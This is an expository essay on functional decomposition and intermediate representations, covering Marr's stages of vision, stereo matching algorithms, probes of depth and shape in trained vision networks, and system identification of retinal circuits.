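# Functional decomposition: splitting a hard task into intermediate representations, and whether trained and biological systems split it the same way

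## What it means to split a task into steps

Functional decomposition means explaining how something works by describing it as a set of simpler functions that pass results to one another. Psychologists use it to explain how people read or do arithmetic, neuroscientists to work out what different brain regions contribute to sight, and engineers to design programs. It also matters to people who study trained neural networks, because training a network to do a task doesn't show them how the network does it.

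The explanation starts from an input-output task, which is a task whose specification consists only of which output each input should produce. Mathematically such a task is a function f, with f(x) the correct output for the input x. A decomposition rewrites f as simpler functions, in the plainest case two of them, one after the other:

f(x) = h(g(x))

The function g computes z = g(x) from the input x, and h computes the output from z. Here z is an intermediate representation, meaning something a system computes from the input and then uses to compute the output. The simpler functions g and h are subroutines.

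Judging distance with two eyes is an everyday example. As the textbook chapter *Depth perception* describes, a person who looks past a raised finger at a tree sees the finger to the right of the tree with the left eye alone, and to the left of the tree with the right eye alone. The sideways difference between an object's positions in the two images is its disparity. In this example, f takes a pair of images to a distance, g finds the same object in both images and returns its disparity, and h converts the disparity into a distance. For two cameras that point straight ahead, h is the formula distance = F × B / disparity, where B is the gap between the cameras and F is the gap between each lens and its image. With B at 6 cm and F at 2 cm, a finger 60 cm away has a disparity of 2 mm, and a tree 6 m away has one of 0.2 mm. Eyes swivel, so a brain would also have to allow for where they point.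 Most of the difficulty is in g, which has to match patches of the left image to patches of the right image.

A quantity can serve as z only if f assigns the same output to any two inputs that share the same z, because h returns the same output for both. Disparity meets this condition because a finger and a pencil with the same disparity are at the same distance, but average brightness does not, since a near wall and a far wall can be equally bright.

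The test is easy to pass, though, because any f has a decomposition in which g returns its input unchanged and h computes all of f. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, the philosopher Robert Cummins suggests that a decomposition has more explanatory interest when its steps are less sophisticated than the whole ability and more different from it in kind, so that more of the explanation lies in how the steps fit together. Matching patches and dividing by a number are both simpler than seeing depth and not much like it.

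### Why the steps help an investigator

Suppose that judging distance takes three steps: picking out points worth matching, pairing them across the two images, and converting disparity into distance. If an investigator has ten candidate accounts of each step, testing each step separately takes at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 tests, while testing whole combinations takes up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. With n steps and k candidates for each, separate testing takes at most n × k tests and combined testing takes up to k to the power n, so the gap widens very fast as n grows.

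In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1962) made the same point about problem solving with the example of a defective safe. The lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so there are 100^10 combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Simon conceded that the example may exaggerate the reduction, because it treats every arrangement as equally likely. Scientists do not guess blindly either, so the figure of 1,000 is a ceiling.

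All of the saving comes from the clicks, since a silent safe with the same ten dials takes the full search. An investigator gets the equivalent of a click by observing or setting z. Measuring the disparity a system has computed lets them check an account of g against pairs of inputs and disparities without knowing h, and setting the disparity lets them check an account of h without knowing g. If they can do neither, they can test only complete chains, and errors can cancel. For example, a matching step that reports half the true disparity and a conversion step that expects half the true disparity will together give perfect distances. Even 1,000 tests may then leave several candidate accounts, since many factorisations fit the same function.

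The counting also holds only if the investigator has the right z in mind and the correct account of each step is among the ten. One way to come up with proposals is to analyze the task itself, which is how David Marr arrived at his stages of vision.

### Three claims about a system and its steps

A scientist who writes that the brain "computes disparity" could be making any of three claims. The first is that the task of judging distance splits into finding disparity and converting it to distance. This is a fact about geometry and doesn't depend on how any visual system works. The second is that brains work out disparity and use it when they judge distance. The third is that a distinct physical part of the brain does this work. Writers often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is poor evidence for another.

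A task can split into steps even if the system that performs it never computes the intermediate quantity. A lookup table with one row for every possible pair of images, and the correct distance beside each, would give the same answers as a system that computes disparity. The geometry of the task would be unchanged, but nothing in the table would correspond to disparity. Cummins points out that sailors used real tables of this kind to predict the tides for centuries, and that Newton's explanation in terms of the moon's gravity did not improve the predictions.

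The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, defended the general principle behind such cases, that two systems could respond identically to every possible input and still differ in their internal processing. His best-known illustration is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up memorised replies. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) introduces a paper which argues that no memorising machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's conversation from a person's. Size is certainly an obstacle. A lookup table covering every pair of black-and-white images of only 100 by 100 pixels would need 2^20,000 rows, a number with about 6,000 digits. So a system that judges distance well on new images must be using some regularity, though not necessarily the one the investigator had in mind.

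An engineer asked to keep a steam engine at constant speed might write a program that measures the speed, compares it with a target, works out a correction and moves the valve. James Watt's governor does the same job with two weighted arms on a spinning spindle. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. The philosopher William Bechtel (1997) observes in *Dynamics and Decomposition* that the governor does have parts with different jobs, and that the angle of the arms carries information about speed. But those jobs do not correspond to the program's operations, so the program describes only one workable way to split the task.

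In the remaining case, a system computes the intermediate quantities, but no distinct part computes each one. Long multiplication is an example. A person multiplying 27 by 32 on paper works out 2 × 7 and 3 × 7 along the way, writes down 54 and 810, and adds 5 and 1 in the tens column to get 864. On Cummins's account, the abilities to multiply 2 by 7 and to add 5 and 1 belong to the whole person and not, as far as anyone knows, to separate components of that person.

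Bechtel uses "decomposition" for finding the component tasks and "localization" for finding the parts that carry them out. The theme of *Discovering Complexity*, which he wrote with Robert Richardson, is that both are rules of thumb that have served biologists well and sometimes misled them. In *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, the psychologist Saul Sternberg makes a similar distinction between processes, which unfold in time and belong on a flow chart, and processors, which are pieces of machinery and belong on a circuit diagram.

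An intermediate representation has to be used in the task as well as present in the system. *Depth perception* reports that the primary visual cortex contains neurons that respond most to a particular direction and amount of disparity. This is good evidence that the brain computes disparity, but it does not on its own establish that judgements of distance depend on those neurons.

### Networks, modules and damage

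An investigator can observe and set every part of a trained network. An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the basic design each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the correct ones. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

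A layered network is therefore a chain of functions, one for each layer, and anyone with a copy of the network can read or overwrite any activation. But this doesn't explain how the network does its task, because the numbers in a middle layer need not correspond to disparity or to anything else with a name. Cummins notes that someone who has trained a network to do a task may have little idea how it does it.

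Researchers also ask whether a network or a brain has modules, which are parts that each carry out one function and that an investigator can change or remove with little effect on other functions. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree. Simon called systems nearly decomposable when the interactions between their parts are weak but not negligible. He compared them to a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by flimsy partitions. If the temperature starts out uneven, after a few hours it is nearly the same throughout each room but still differs between rooms. After several days it is nearly the same throughout the building. The rooms behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

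Researchers disagree about whether living things have parts like this. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* argues that most complex biological systems violate both assumptions, because what a part does depends on its context and on constraints that act on the whole. Bechtel had answered an earlier version of this objection with a weaker claim, that parts can make different contributions while sharing a great deal of information. The map of the macaque visual system that he cites has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible, yet researchers still assign colour, shape and movement to different regions. The weaker standard seems more useful, since few interesting systems would meet a stricter one.

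The classic way to look for modules is to damage part of a system and see which tasks suffer. A lesion removes or silences part of a brain or a chip. An ablation does the same to part of a trained network, for example by setting the activations of some neurons to zero. If removing part A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, the result is called a single dissociation. This is weak evidence for modules, because task 1 may be harder and so suffer from any damage. In a double dissociation, removing part B also impairs task 2 but spares task 1. The textbook example comes from nineteenth-century neurology. Paul Broca's patients could understand speech but could hardly produce it, while Carl Wernicke's patients spoke fluently but in a jumble and understood little. The two groups had damage in different areas of the brain.

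### Steps in series and separate machinery

A double dissociation is evidence that separate tasks use separate machinery, but it is much less informative about successive steps within one task. For example, a system might judge distance by computing disparity and then converting it to distance. Destroying either step ruins the judgement, so the two kinds of damage look alike. Testing a second task that uses disparity, such as saying which of two objects is nearer, helps only a little. Losing the disparity step ruins both tasks, and losing the conversion step ruins only the distance judgement. Damage to either step never ruins the second task alone, which a double dissociation would require.

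Sternberg makes this point with an experiment by Merabet and colleagues, in which people felt patterns of raised dots and rated either their roughness or the distance between the dots. Magnetic stimulation of the brain area for touch made the roughness ratings about 21% less sensitive and had no clear effect on the distance ratings. Stimulation of the visual cortex made the distance ratings about 16% less sensitive and barely changed the roughness ratings. Both tasks presumably involve moving the fingers, forming a percept, extracting one dimension from it and choosing a number. This clean double dissociation does not show which of these steps differs between the tasks, or whether either task really divides into such steps.

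To find the steps within a task, Sternberg recommends keeping the task fixed and looking for two experimental changes, each affecting a different step and only that step. He calls this property of the steps separate modifiability. In one of his examples, from Pinel and colleagues, people decided whether a number was larger or smaller than 65. Writing the number as a word instead of in digits slowed them by about 204 milliseconds, and choosing numbers closer to 65 slowed them by about 159 milliseconds. When both changes applied, the total delay was within 4 milliseconds of the sum of the two. This is the expected result if people first read the number and then compare it with 65, and each change slows only one of those steps.

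Brain scans from the same experiment gave mostly the same result. Activity in nine regions depended on how the number was written, and activity in seven others depended on how close it was to 65. On average, the other change had little effect in either group. But by Sternberg's analysis, closeness also had some influence in three of the nine regions, and the way the experimenters picked regions may have made the division look neater than it was. He also warns that failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none, so anyone who reports that a step was unaffected has to report how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

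## How Marr derived the stages of vision from the task

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr made the best-known attempt to work out intermediate representations by analyzing a task. He first asked what any system would have to compute to get from images to a description of the objects in front of it, and only then asked how neurons might do it.

### Three levels of explanation

Marr introduced his method with the example of a supermarket cash register. He asked what the machine computes and why, a level of explanation he called computational theory. The register adds prices because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr argued that only addition satisfies these rules.

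The next level covers the representation and the algorithm. A cash register might represent prices as decimal digits, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum passes 9. At the level of implementation, transistors, gears or a child with a pencil might carry out this procedure. Each level leaves many options open at the level below.

Each of Marr's stages of vision is a choice of representation. The choice matters because each representation makes some information explicit and leaves the rest hard to recover. In decimal notation, for example, 1000 is obviously a power of ten. In binary the same number is 1111101000, which makes this harder to see, though powers of two become easy to recognize.

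### From an image to a shape

Before choosing representations, Marr had to decide what vision is for. A 1973 lecture by Elizabeth Warrington, who studied patients with brain damage, helped him decide. Patients with damage to the right parietal lobe could recognise a bucket from the side, but when they saw it from above they denied that it could be one. Patients with damage on the left often couldn't name an object or say what it was for, but they could convey that they had understood its shape, even from an unusual angle. Marr gives no numbers, but the pattern is a double dissociation. He concluded that vision can recover an object's shape without any knowledge of what the object is, and that its main purpose is to describe shapes and their positions.

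Marr doubted that any system could do this in one step. In *Representing Visual Information* (1977), he had argued that the early representations depend mostly on what a system can compute from an image, while later ones can be suited to recognition. His sequence starts with the image, which gives only the brightness at each point, and has three stages after it.

The primal sketch makes explicit where brightness changes and how those changes are arranged. It contains edges, blobs, the ends of lines, and groups of these. Later processes need it because a sharp change in brightness usually comes from something physical, such as a scratch, a shadow or the rim of a mug, while a single brightness value can't be matched to a particular spot on a surface.

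The 2½-D sketch makes explicit the orientation of each visible patch of surface, its rough distance from the viewer, and the places where either changes abruptly. Marr drew it as a field of little needles, each showing which way the surface tilts. It combines information from several sources, including stereo vision, motion, shading and texture. But it describes surfaces relative to the viewer, so its description of a mug changes whenever the viewer moves, which makes it hard to compare with a shape stored in memory.

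The 3-D model therefore describes the mug in coordinates fixed to the mug, so ideally the description is the same from every viewpoint. It represents a shape as an arrangement of axes with simple volumes attached, and it can describe each part in more detail the same way.

### The case for modules

Marr also expected the processes that feed the 2½-D sketch to be largely independent modules, though he allowed weak interactions between them. He argued that if every part of a large computation depends on every other part, a small change in one place requires compensating changes in many others, which makes the whole very hard for a programmer to debug or for natural selection to improve. This gives a reason to expect modules in a brain, but it does not establish whether evolution favours them in practice.

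Marr's evidence came from the random-dot stereogram, which the vision scientist Bela Julesz invented. It consists of two computer-generated sheets of random black and white squares, identical except that a central square region is shifted slightly to one side in one of them. Either sheet alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees a different sheet, a square appears to float above the background.

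The stereogram shows that people can compute disparity without recognising anything first. Neither eye's image contains an object to recognise, and the square becomes visible only once the two images are combined. Stereo vision might instead have depended on recognition. A visual system could find an oak tree in each image, then the trunk, then the lowest branch on the right, and so match the fine details with little doubt. Recognition could still help when a real tree is in view, and Marr thought it probably helped a little.

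### Matching the two eyes' images

Marr and Poggio (1979), in *A computational theory of human stereo vision*, use a row of four identical dots to show why matching the two eyes' images is hard. Each eye sees four dots, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to match a left dot with a right dot. Only 4 of these matches are correct, and the other 12 are false targets. Even if every dot must have exactly one partner, 24 complete pairings remain. One of them reverses the order of the dots, which would put them in a line receding from the viewer. People see four dots side by side and never the receding line, although nothing in the two images rules it out.

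The missing information has to come from facts about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and matter comes in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. Marr turned these facts into three constraints on matching. Compatibility allows two items to match only if the same physical mark could have produced both, so a black dot can match only a black dot. Uniqueness allows each item at most one partner, except in rare cases where one mark lies directly behind another from one eye's position. Continuity requires disparity to vary smoothly except at the edges of objects, which take up only a small part of an image.

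A slightly wrong constraint spoils the result. Some earlier stereo algorithms allowed only one surface in each direction from the viewer. This fails when someone looks into a shallow lake and sees both the water's surface and the bottom. The correct rule is that each visible mark lies on only one surface.

Marr then argued that the three constraints are enough to determine the correct matches. If a white surface has black dots on a fraction v of its positions, then at the correct disparity every dot in the left image matches its counterpart in the right image, so the density of matches is v. At a wrong disparity, a match occurs only when two unrelated dots happen to line up, so the density is v². With v at 5%, a patch of 1,000 positions has about 50 matches at the correct disparity and 2.5 at each wrong one. With v at 50%, the figures are 500 and 250. By continuity, the correct matches in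 a patch lie at nearly the same disparity, and by uniqueness, only one of the competing sets can be kept, so the densest set is chosen. The argument holds only if the patches are large enough to show the difference in density, disparity changes slowly, and the dot density is at least about 2%.

Marr and Poggio had built an algorithm that applies the constraints directly. It uses a grid of simple processors, one for every combination of position and disparity. A processor starts at 1 if two black dots could match there, and at 0 otherwise. It receives support from neighbours at the same disparity, which implements continuity, and inhibition from rivals along the line of sight of either eye, which implements uniqueness. On each round, every processor computes

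score = active neighbours − ε × active rivals + starting value

and switches to 1 if the score exceeds a threshold, or to 0 if it doesn't. The constant ε sets the strength of the inhibition.

Some made-up settings show why this works. Suppose half the positions are black, there are seven possible disparities, each processor has 20 neighbours and 12 rivals, ε is 0.5 and the threshold is 6. On the first round, a correct match has on average 10 active neighbours and 6 active rivals, so it scores 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 and stays on. A false match has only 5 active neighbours. It has 7 active rivals, because the correct matches for both its dots are always among them, so it scores 5 − 3.5 + 1 = 2.5 and switches off. A blank spot at the correct disparity has 10 active neighbours and no active rivals, so it switches on, which fills in the surface between the dots. The algorithm needs several rounds because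 these are averages and individual processors will be wrong at first. In Marr's own example, with 50% density and seven disparities, the network settled within 14 rounds.

The algorithm solves stereograms well, but Marr and Poggio came to think that people solve them differently. Some people can still fuse a stereogram when one image is 15% larger than the other, or badly out of focus. Human stereo vision also relies heavily on eye movements, which the algorithm doesn't need. Marr added, without much confidence, that the algorithm would be too slow in the brain because neurons would need at least 50 milliseconds per round.

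Their replacement algorithm starts with blurred copies of the two images. Blurring leaves few features to match, so false targets are rare even over a wide range of disparities. The rough result guides the eyes into a position where finer details nearly line up, and the system then matches those details over a narrow range. The new algorithm relies on the same physical constraints as the old one. The analysis of the task had been correct, even though the earlier algorithm was wrong about the steps people take.

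### Depth and orientation in trained networks

Trained vision networks offer a test that Marr didn't have. Most of them learn to label, describe or generate images without labels for depth or surface orientation. If computing these properties helps produce the outputs, some of the networks might do it anyway.

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, looked for depth and surface orientation in ten networks. They kept each network fixed and trained a probe, a small model that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict both quantities at every pixel. DINOv2, a self-supervised network (one that learns from images without labels), gave the best results. Its probe recovered details as fine as a cow's ear and the legs of a chair. The image generator Stable Diffusion was a close second, and a network trained to classify images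 also did reasonably well. CLIP, which learns to match images to captions, did poorly, and its probe seemed to rely on rules of thumb such as "floor pixels are close".

These probes were small non-linear networks, so they may have computed some of the depth and orientation information themselves. They can't have computed all of it, or CLIP would have scored as well as DINOv2. DINOv2's errors on depth and on orientation were only weakly correlated (0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels). Marr's 2½-D sketch would keep the two quantities consistent, so the weak correlation is some evidence against a single sketch of that kind, although the two separate probes also add errors of their own.

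Image generators can output maps of surface depth and orientation. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, gave Google's Nano Banana Pro a little extra training on vision tasks mixed in with its usual data. Averaged over four datasets, its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for 92.9% of pixels, against 91.8% for the specialist model Depth Anything 3. Its average error on surface orientation was 18.9 degrees, against 19.6 for the best specialist. Some generators need no extra training. In *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026), the editor FireRed had an average orientation error of 17.7 degrees on indoor photographs when asked for a map. LongCat's error was 67.9 degrees, but it often drew a stylised picture instead of the standard map, so its error is weak evidence about what the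 model represents.

Such results show that a generator can work out surfaces on request, but not whether it uses them when it draws an ordinary picture. Testing that requires changing the representation and observing the output. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) did this in *Beyond Surface Statistics* with Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by removing noise over a series of steps. A linear probe read depth with an error of 0.47 at the last of 15 steps, compared with 0.95 on a network with random weights. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, while the picture still looked like noise to a person. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would read a different depth map, and let the network finish. The depth of the new pictures differed from the intended map by a median of 0.63, compared with 1.02 for a null baseline. All these errors are relative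 to depth estimates from another network. Even so, this is good evidence that depth is an intermediate representation in Stable Diffusion, though it doesn't show that a classifier uses depth to classify.

### Shape from every side

The evidence for anything like Marr's 3-D model is weaker. When El Banani and colleagues used the networks' features to match points between two photographs of the same object, the matches were good if the camera had moved a little but poor if it had moved a lot. Stable Diffusion's features still matched the nose of an aeroplane across very different angles, but they confused the left stabiliser on the tail with the right one. We would expect these errors from a system that represents parts and visible surfaces but has no coordinates fixed to the aeroplane.

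*SeeSE3* (Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in a network's features track the camera's movement through a still scene. A linear readout mostly failed, and for DINOv2 it did worse than always guessing the average movement. The movement became readable only after a small extra network, trained on known camera positions, rearranged the features. The choice of test matters too, and *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) argues that depth probes are not always the best way to compare model families.

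In one test, a network trained to predict the depth of surfaces judged shape much better than a network without that training. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested VGGT, which learns to predict depth and camera position from several views of a scene. Each trial showed two images of one object from different angles and a third image of a different object, and the task was to find the odd one out. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. A large version of DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's input features, scored 28.5.

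The researchers used different methods to get answers from the two networks, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. But the result fits Marr's idea that vision works out shape from visible surfaces. It gives less support to his final stage, because VGGT's answers came from its confidence in matching surfaces between pairs of images, which doesn't require a description fixed to the object.

### Recognition from texture and patches

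Networks can also name objects without following anything like this sequence. BagNet, for example, classifies a photograph by adding up evidence from small patches, ignoring how they fit together. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on pictures that defeat this strategy. The same 16 square patches form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly, which happens by chance less than 2% of the time.

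BagNet scored near chance. Comparing two networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, was more informative. One, trained on labelled images, scored 76.4% on ImageNet and 23.6% on the anagrams. The other, SigLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 75.0% and 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracy alone would not have revealed that they used such different information.

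The researchers also interfered with DINOv2, which scored 61% on the anagrams. It divides an image into patches that exchange information at each layer. The score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could do so only with more distant patches. So DINOv2 uses the overall arrangement of parts. But that arrangement is two-dimensional, and a network could solve every anagram without representing depth.

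The claim that standard image classifiers rely mainly on texture comes from an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues with composite pictures, such as the outline of an aeroplane filled with the texture of clocks. Networks tended to answer "clock" and people "aeroplane". In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture also covered the background, and that people chose their answers from icons showing outlines. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture and 83% when the image was cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A better training recipe raised the network's figure to 62%. Without that recipe, the network seems to have depended mostly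 on the shapes of small parts, rather than on texture or Marr's 3-D model.

### Objections to a fixed sequence

These networks make it hard to maintain that recognition has to pass through a 3-D model. In his foreword to the 2010 edition of *Vision*, Shimon Ullman notes that computer vision had by then turned almost entirely to recognising objects by their appearance from particular views. The best reply is that Marr wanted to explain more than how people name objects. Being able to name a bucket isn't enough to pick it up, and Warrington's patients could perceive the shape of objects they couldn't name. Ullman thinks that people use both 3-D and view-based representations. If so, Marr was right that people represent three-dimensional shape, but he was wrong that recognition always depends on it.

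Another difficulty is that information in the brain also flows from higher visual areas back to earlier ones. Marr treated early vision as nearly self-contained, but according to Ullman, these signals appear to have significant effects on the primary visual cortex. Marr could answer that his principle allows weak interactions, and that people can see depth in stereograms without any help from recognition. He could then defend the order in which the quantities depend on each other, but not a wiring diagram in which signals travel only one way. A system still needs disparity to get distance from two eyes, whatever helped it find the disparity.

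The 2½-D sketch was largely a conjecture. Marr admitted that nobody had tested it seriously and that it might not exist in the form he described. His evidence was indirect. People judge the orientation of a surface to within a degree or two, but they are poor at comparing the distances of surfaces in different parts of a scene. He inferred that the brain stores orientation directly rather than calculating it from stored depths. The networks partly support his conjecture, because depth and orientation turn up in systems that nobody trained to compute them. Stable Diffusion settles depth before the details of the picture, the reverse of Marr's order, but it is turning words into an image, so there is no reason to expect it to follow the order a viewer does.

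Marr's whole sequence of stages depends on his decision about what vision is for. He recognized this, and described the housefly as a contrast. Part of its visual system makes it land whenever the scene ahead expands fast enough, and another part steers it towards small moving patches. The fly sometimes chases a falling leaf, but the mistake does it little harm, and Marr thought it very unlikely that the fly represents surfaces at all. An image classifier likewise only has to produce the right label, which may not require computing distance. A classifier that never computes distance is therefore not evidence against Marr's account of human vision.

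## What input-output measurements reveal about internal stages

Marr worked out his stages of vision by analyzing the task. Investigators can also start from measurements. In system identification, as engineers call it, they give a system many inputs, record its outputs and look for a model that produces the same outputs. If the best model has internal stages, the system may have them too, but very different stages can produce the same outputs.

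### From stimuli to a tested model

In *Neural Circuit Inference from Function to Structure*, Real, Asari and colleagues (2017) followed the standard procedure with a salamander retina. They first chose a stimulus, a row of vertical bars that each flickered at random, 60 times a second. They then recorded about 200 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain, and selected 30 with stable responses. Next they chose a model class, a family of models with the same structure but different values for some adjustable numbers, or parameters. For each cell, they fitted the parameters to about 80% of the data so that the model explained as much of the variation in the cell's firing rate as possible. Finally, they tested the model on the remaining 20%. This last step matters because a model with enough parameters can reproduce chance patterns in the data used to fit it.

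Choosing a model class is hard when nobody knows what kind of rule the system follows. In *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks*, Costabile, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023) simulated neurons with known rules and tried to predict their responses. A simple weighted sum of the inputs failed in most cases. A richer formula did much better, but the researchers had designed it with the rules in mind. A small neural network predicted the responses well without that help, though its parameters are harder to interpret.

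The choice of stimuli matters too. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a guide for engineers, warns that a model's wrong structure often causes larger errors than noise does. It therefore recommends stimuli that resemble the conditions in which the model will be used.

### Filters and nonlinearities

Many of these models consist of two kinds of block. A linear filter computes each output as a weighted sum of the present and past inputs:

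y(t) = w₀ x(t) + w₁ x(t − 1) + w₂ x(t − 2) + …

Doubling the input to a linear filter doubles its output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. Depending on its weights, a filter might smooth a signal or pick out sudden changes. A static nonlinearity applies a fixed rule to the current value only. A common one is the rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. Models of neurons often end with a rectifier because a firing rate can't be negative.

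A filter followed by a static nonlinearity N forms a linear-nonlinear cascade, the usual starting point for modelling a sensory neuron:

y(t) = N(w₀ x(t) + w₁ x(t − 1) + w₂ x(t − 2) + …)

In *Identification of Block-Oriented Nonlinear Systems starting from Linear Approximations*, Schoukens and Tiels (2016) survey models that join blocks in series, in parallel or in feedback loops. The signals between blocks are the models' intermediate representations.

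### Why outputs alone do not fix the middle

Suppose a system computes f(x) = h(g(x)), with z = g(x) as before. Take any invertible transformation T, meaning one that another transformation, T⁻¹, exactly undoes. Now replace g with a subroutine that computes T(g(x)), and replace h with one that applies T⁻¹ before doing what h did. The new system computes

h(T⁻¹(T(g(x)))) = h(g(x)) = f(x)

Suppose a system maps each input to an intermediate representation z, then maps z to an output. A second system could compute T(z) instead, where T is any invertible function, and undo T before computing the output. The two systems produce the same output for every input, so no amount of input-output data can distinguish them.

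Some choices of T are harmless, such as a switch from millimetres to inches, but others change what the parts of the system represent. If z consists of the brightness of an image's left and right halves, T could replace these two values with their sum and difference. Only the original system would then have a neuron that responds to the left half alone. We also can't tell from the outputs whether g computes extra quantities that h ignores.

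When two linear stages are connected in series, measuring only the input and final output can leave the gain of each stage unknown. Gains of 2 and 6 produce a total gain of 12, as do gains of 3 and 4. Swapping the order of the stages can also leave the output unchanged. Suppose stage A adds half of the previous input to the current one, and stage B subtracts the previous input from the current one. The table shows the response to a single pulse of size 4, with and without a rectifier between the stages.

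| Arrangement | Signal after the first stage | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4, 2, 0 | 4, −2, −2 |
| B, then A | 4, −4, 0 | 4, −2, −2 |
| A, rectifier, then B | 4, 2, 0 | 4, −2, −2 |
| B, rectifier, then A | 4, −4, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |

Without the rectifier, both orders give the same output for a single pulse. Their outputs also match for every other input, because any input is a series of pulses and a linear system adds up its responses to them.

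### What narrows the choice

With the rectifier, the order of the stages affects the output. The derivation above still holds, but it allows the new subroutines to take any form. An investigator who knows that each stage is a filter followed by a rectifier can reject most alternative decompositions.

Some exchanges between stages leave the output unchanged. For example, doubling a signal before a rectifier and halving it afterwards has no net effect, and a delay can move from one side of the rectifier to the other. An investigator may also know the combined effect of two filters without knowing what each contributes. *Parametric identification of parallel Wiener-Hammerstein systems* (2017) addresses this with an algorithm that tries every way of dividing the combined filter's components between the front and the back, fits the nonlinearity each time, and keeps the division with the smallest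 error. With ten components, there are up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 divisions.

Internal stages are harder to identify in systems with feedback. Schoukens and Tiels show that two different feedback loops can behave identically. In a made-up example, one loop subtracts the cube of its output from the input and doubles the result, while another subtracts half of its output from the input and takes the cube root. Both satisfy y³ + y/2 = x, so an input of 1.5 gives an output of 1 in either loop. The signal after the subtraction is 0.5 in the first loop and 1 in the second, but we can't tell from the output which loop is present. Sometimes one of the loops is physically impossible. If the linear block in one loop includes a delay, the equivalent loop would have to respond to future inputs.

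*Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet et al., 2021) proved how far input-output measurements can determine the weights of a network with a single layer of hidden units (those between the input and the output), each of which rectifies a weighted sum of the inputs. As an experimenter gradually changes the input, the output follows a straight line until a hidden unit crosses its threshold, where the line bends. The positions of the bends reveal the weights. If the hidden units were linear, there would be no bends, and an invertible linear map T could mix the units freely without changing the output. With rectifiers, the units can only be renumbered, or a unit's input weights scaled up and its output weights scaled down to match.

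The theorem requires that every hidden unit has connections on both sides, that no two units duplicate each other, and that all the weights into the hidden layer are positive or zero. The last condition does a lot of work. The network also has direct connections from input to output, and for any number s,

max(0, s) = s + max(0, −s)

A unit that switches on when s is positive can be replaced by one that switches on when s is negative, provided the direct connections make up the difference. Knowing the signs of the weights rules out this swap, and anatomists often know whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets. In simulations with finite data, Bagherian and colleagues recovered most of a circuit with about 500 free weights when they knew the signs, but failed when they didn't.

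Recording or injecting a signal between the stages reveals their order more directly. In the linear example, the signal recorded there would be 4, 2, 0 if A comes first and 4, −4, 0 if B comes first. Injecting a pulse of 4 between the stages would also reveal the order, since the output would be 4, −4, 0 if the second stage is B and 4, 2, 0 if it is A.

### Model stages and real neurons in the retina

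The retina is a good test case because researchers know roughly how it is wired. Light-sensitive cells drive bipolar cells, which drive ganglion cells, while amacrine cells carry signals sideways. Real and colleagues first fitted a linear-nonlinear cascade with 187 parameters, which explained a median of 25% of the variance in firing rate. They then replaced its single filter with many identical copies of a small module. Each copy represented a bipolar cell and consisted of a filter and a nonlinearity. This model explained 29% of the variance with 68 parameters. Adding feedback at both stages and delays for the amacrine cells raised that to 42%.

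The fit also distinguished the two stages. In many cells, the feedback around the bipolar modules differed from the feedback around the ganglion cell. Swapping the two made the predictions worse, and further fitting restored the original arrangement.

The fitting had used only the responses of ganglion cells, so Real and colleagues tested whether the modules resembled bipolar cells by recording from six of them. They compared these recordings with models of 14 ganglion cells that received the bipolar cells' signals. The median width of the region each responded to was 243 micrometres for the modules, 315 for the bipolar cells and 398 for the ganglion cells. The difference between the modules and the bipolar cells was not statistically significant, though the sample was small.

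The researchers also injected current into the bipolar cells and observed the effect on ganglion cells. As in the models, the effect was excitatory nearby and inhibitory further away, but the excitatory zone had a radius of 368 micrometres, compared with 197 in the models. The two radii are not strictly equivalent, because the experiment measured one bipolar cell's effect on many ganglion cells, while the models describe many modules' effect on one ganglion cell. The match is better evidence for the general layout than for the exact distances. The researchers assumed the layer of modules existed, based on anatomy, and inferred how the modules behave.

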